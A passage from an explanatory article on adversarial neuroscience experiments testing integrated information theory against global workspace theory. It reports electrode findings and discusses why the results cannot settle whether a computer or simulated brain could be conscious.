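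| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The back and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; the planned measure supported neither theory, but an exploratory one found brief links with the prefrontal cortex |

Electrodes at the back of the cortex distinguished faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 70 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. Activity at 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long the image was shown. IIT passed this test by the agreed criteria, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face remained visible. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response at both the start and the end of the image.

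The missing response at the end is hard to blame on the methods, because they detected such responses in visual areas. The missing synchrony is somewhat weaker evidence against IIT, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where its supporters expected to find it, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues call the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, but leave readers to weigh the theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later assessment, argues that the more important lesson is about measurement, since other theories share some of the predictions that failed.

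Even if all of IIT's predictions had succeeded in the experiment, that would not have shown that a simulated brain lacks experience. Ferrante and colleagues write that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they tested claims about where and when each operates in the brain. A theorist can change those claims and keep the core. IIT's conclusion about computers depends entirely on its core, which includes phi, the exclusion rule and the conditions on larger units. Tononi and Koch could therefore move the main complex to another part of the cortex without changing their conclusion about processors.

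Similarly, workspace theory's account of human brains would have gained support if the prefrontal cortex had ignited at the end of each image. A functionalist could take that result as a reason to look for a workspace in a simulation. But Anil Seth could accept the same result and still deny that broadcasting is enough for consciousness without a living body.

IIT's claim that computers lack experience is harder to test than the existence of black holes, which Tononi and Koch use as a comparison. General relativity passed other tests, and astronomers could then look for the effects of black holes on nearby stars and gas. Under IIT, a computer's lack of experience need not have any comparable effect, because the computer could behave exactly as a conscious being would. If IIT came to explain a wide range of facts about human experience better than its rivals, that would be some reason to trust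 its claim about machines. The 2025 results do not yet show that it does.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for experiments on non-human primates and mice. Ferrante and colleagues expect animal studies to supply recordings from single neurons, which their own study lacked. Such recordings would also help check simulations of mouse cortex. But neural wiring, function and living tissue occur together in these animals, as they do in people, whereas a computer running a brain model separates them. The animal experiments therefore cannot by themselves show which of the three a machine would need to be conscious.
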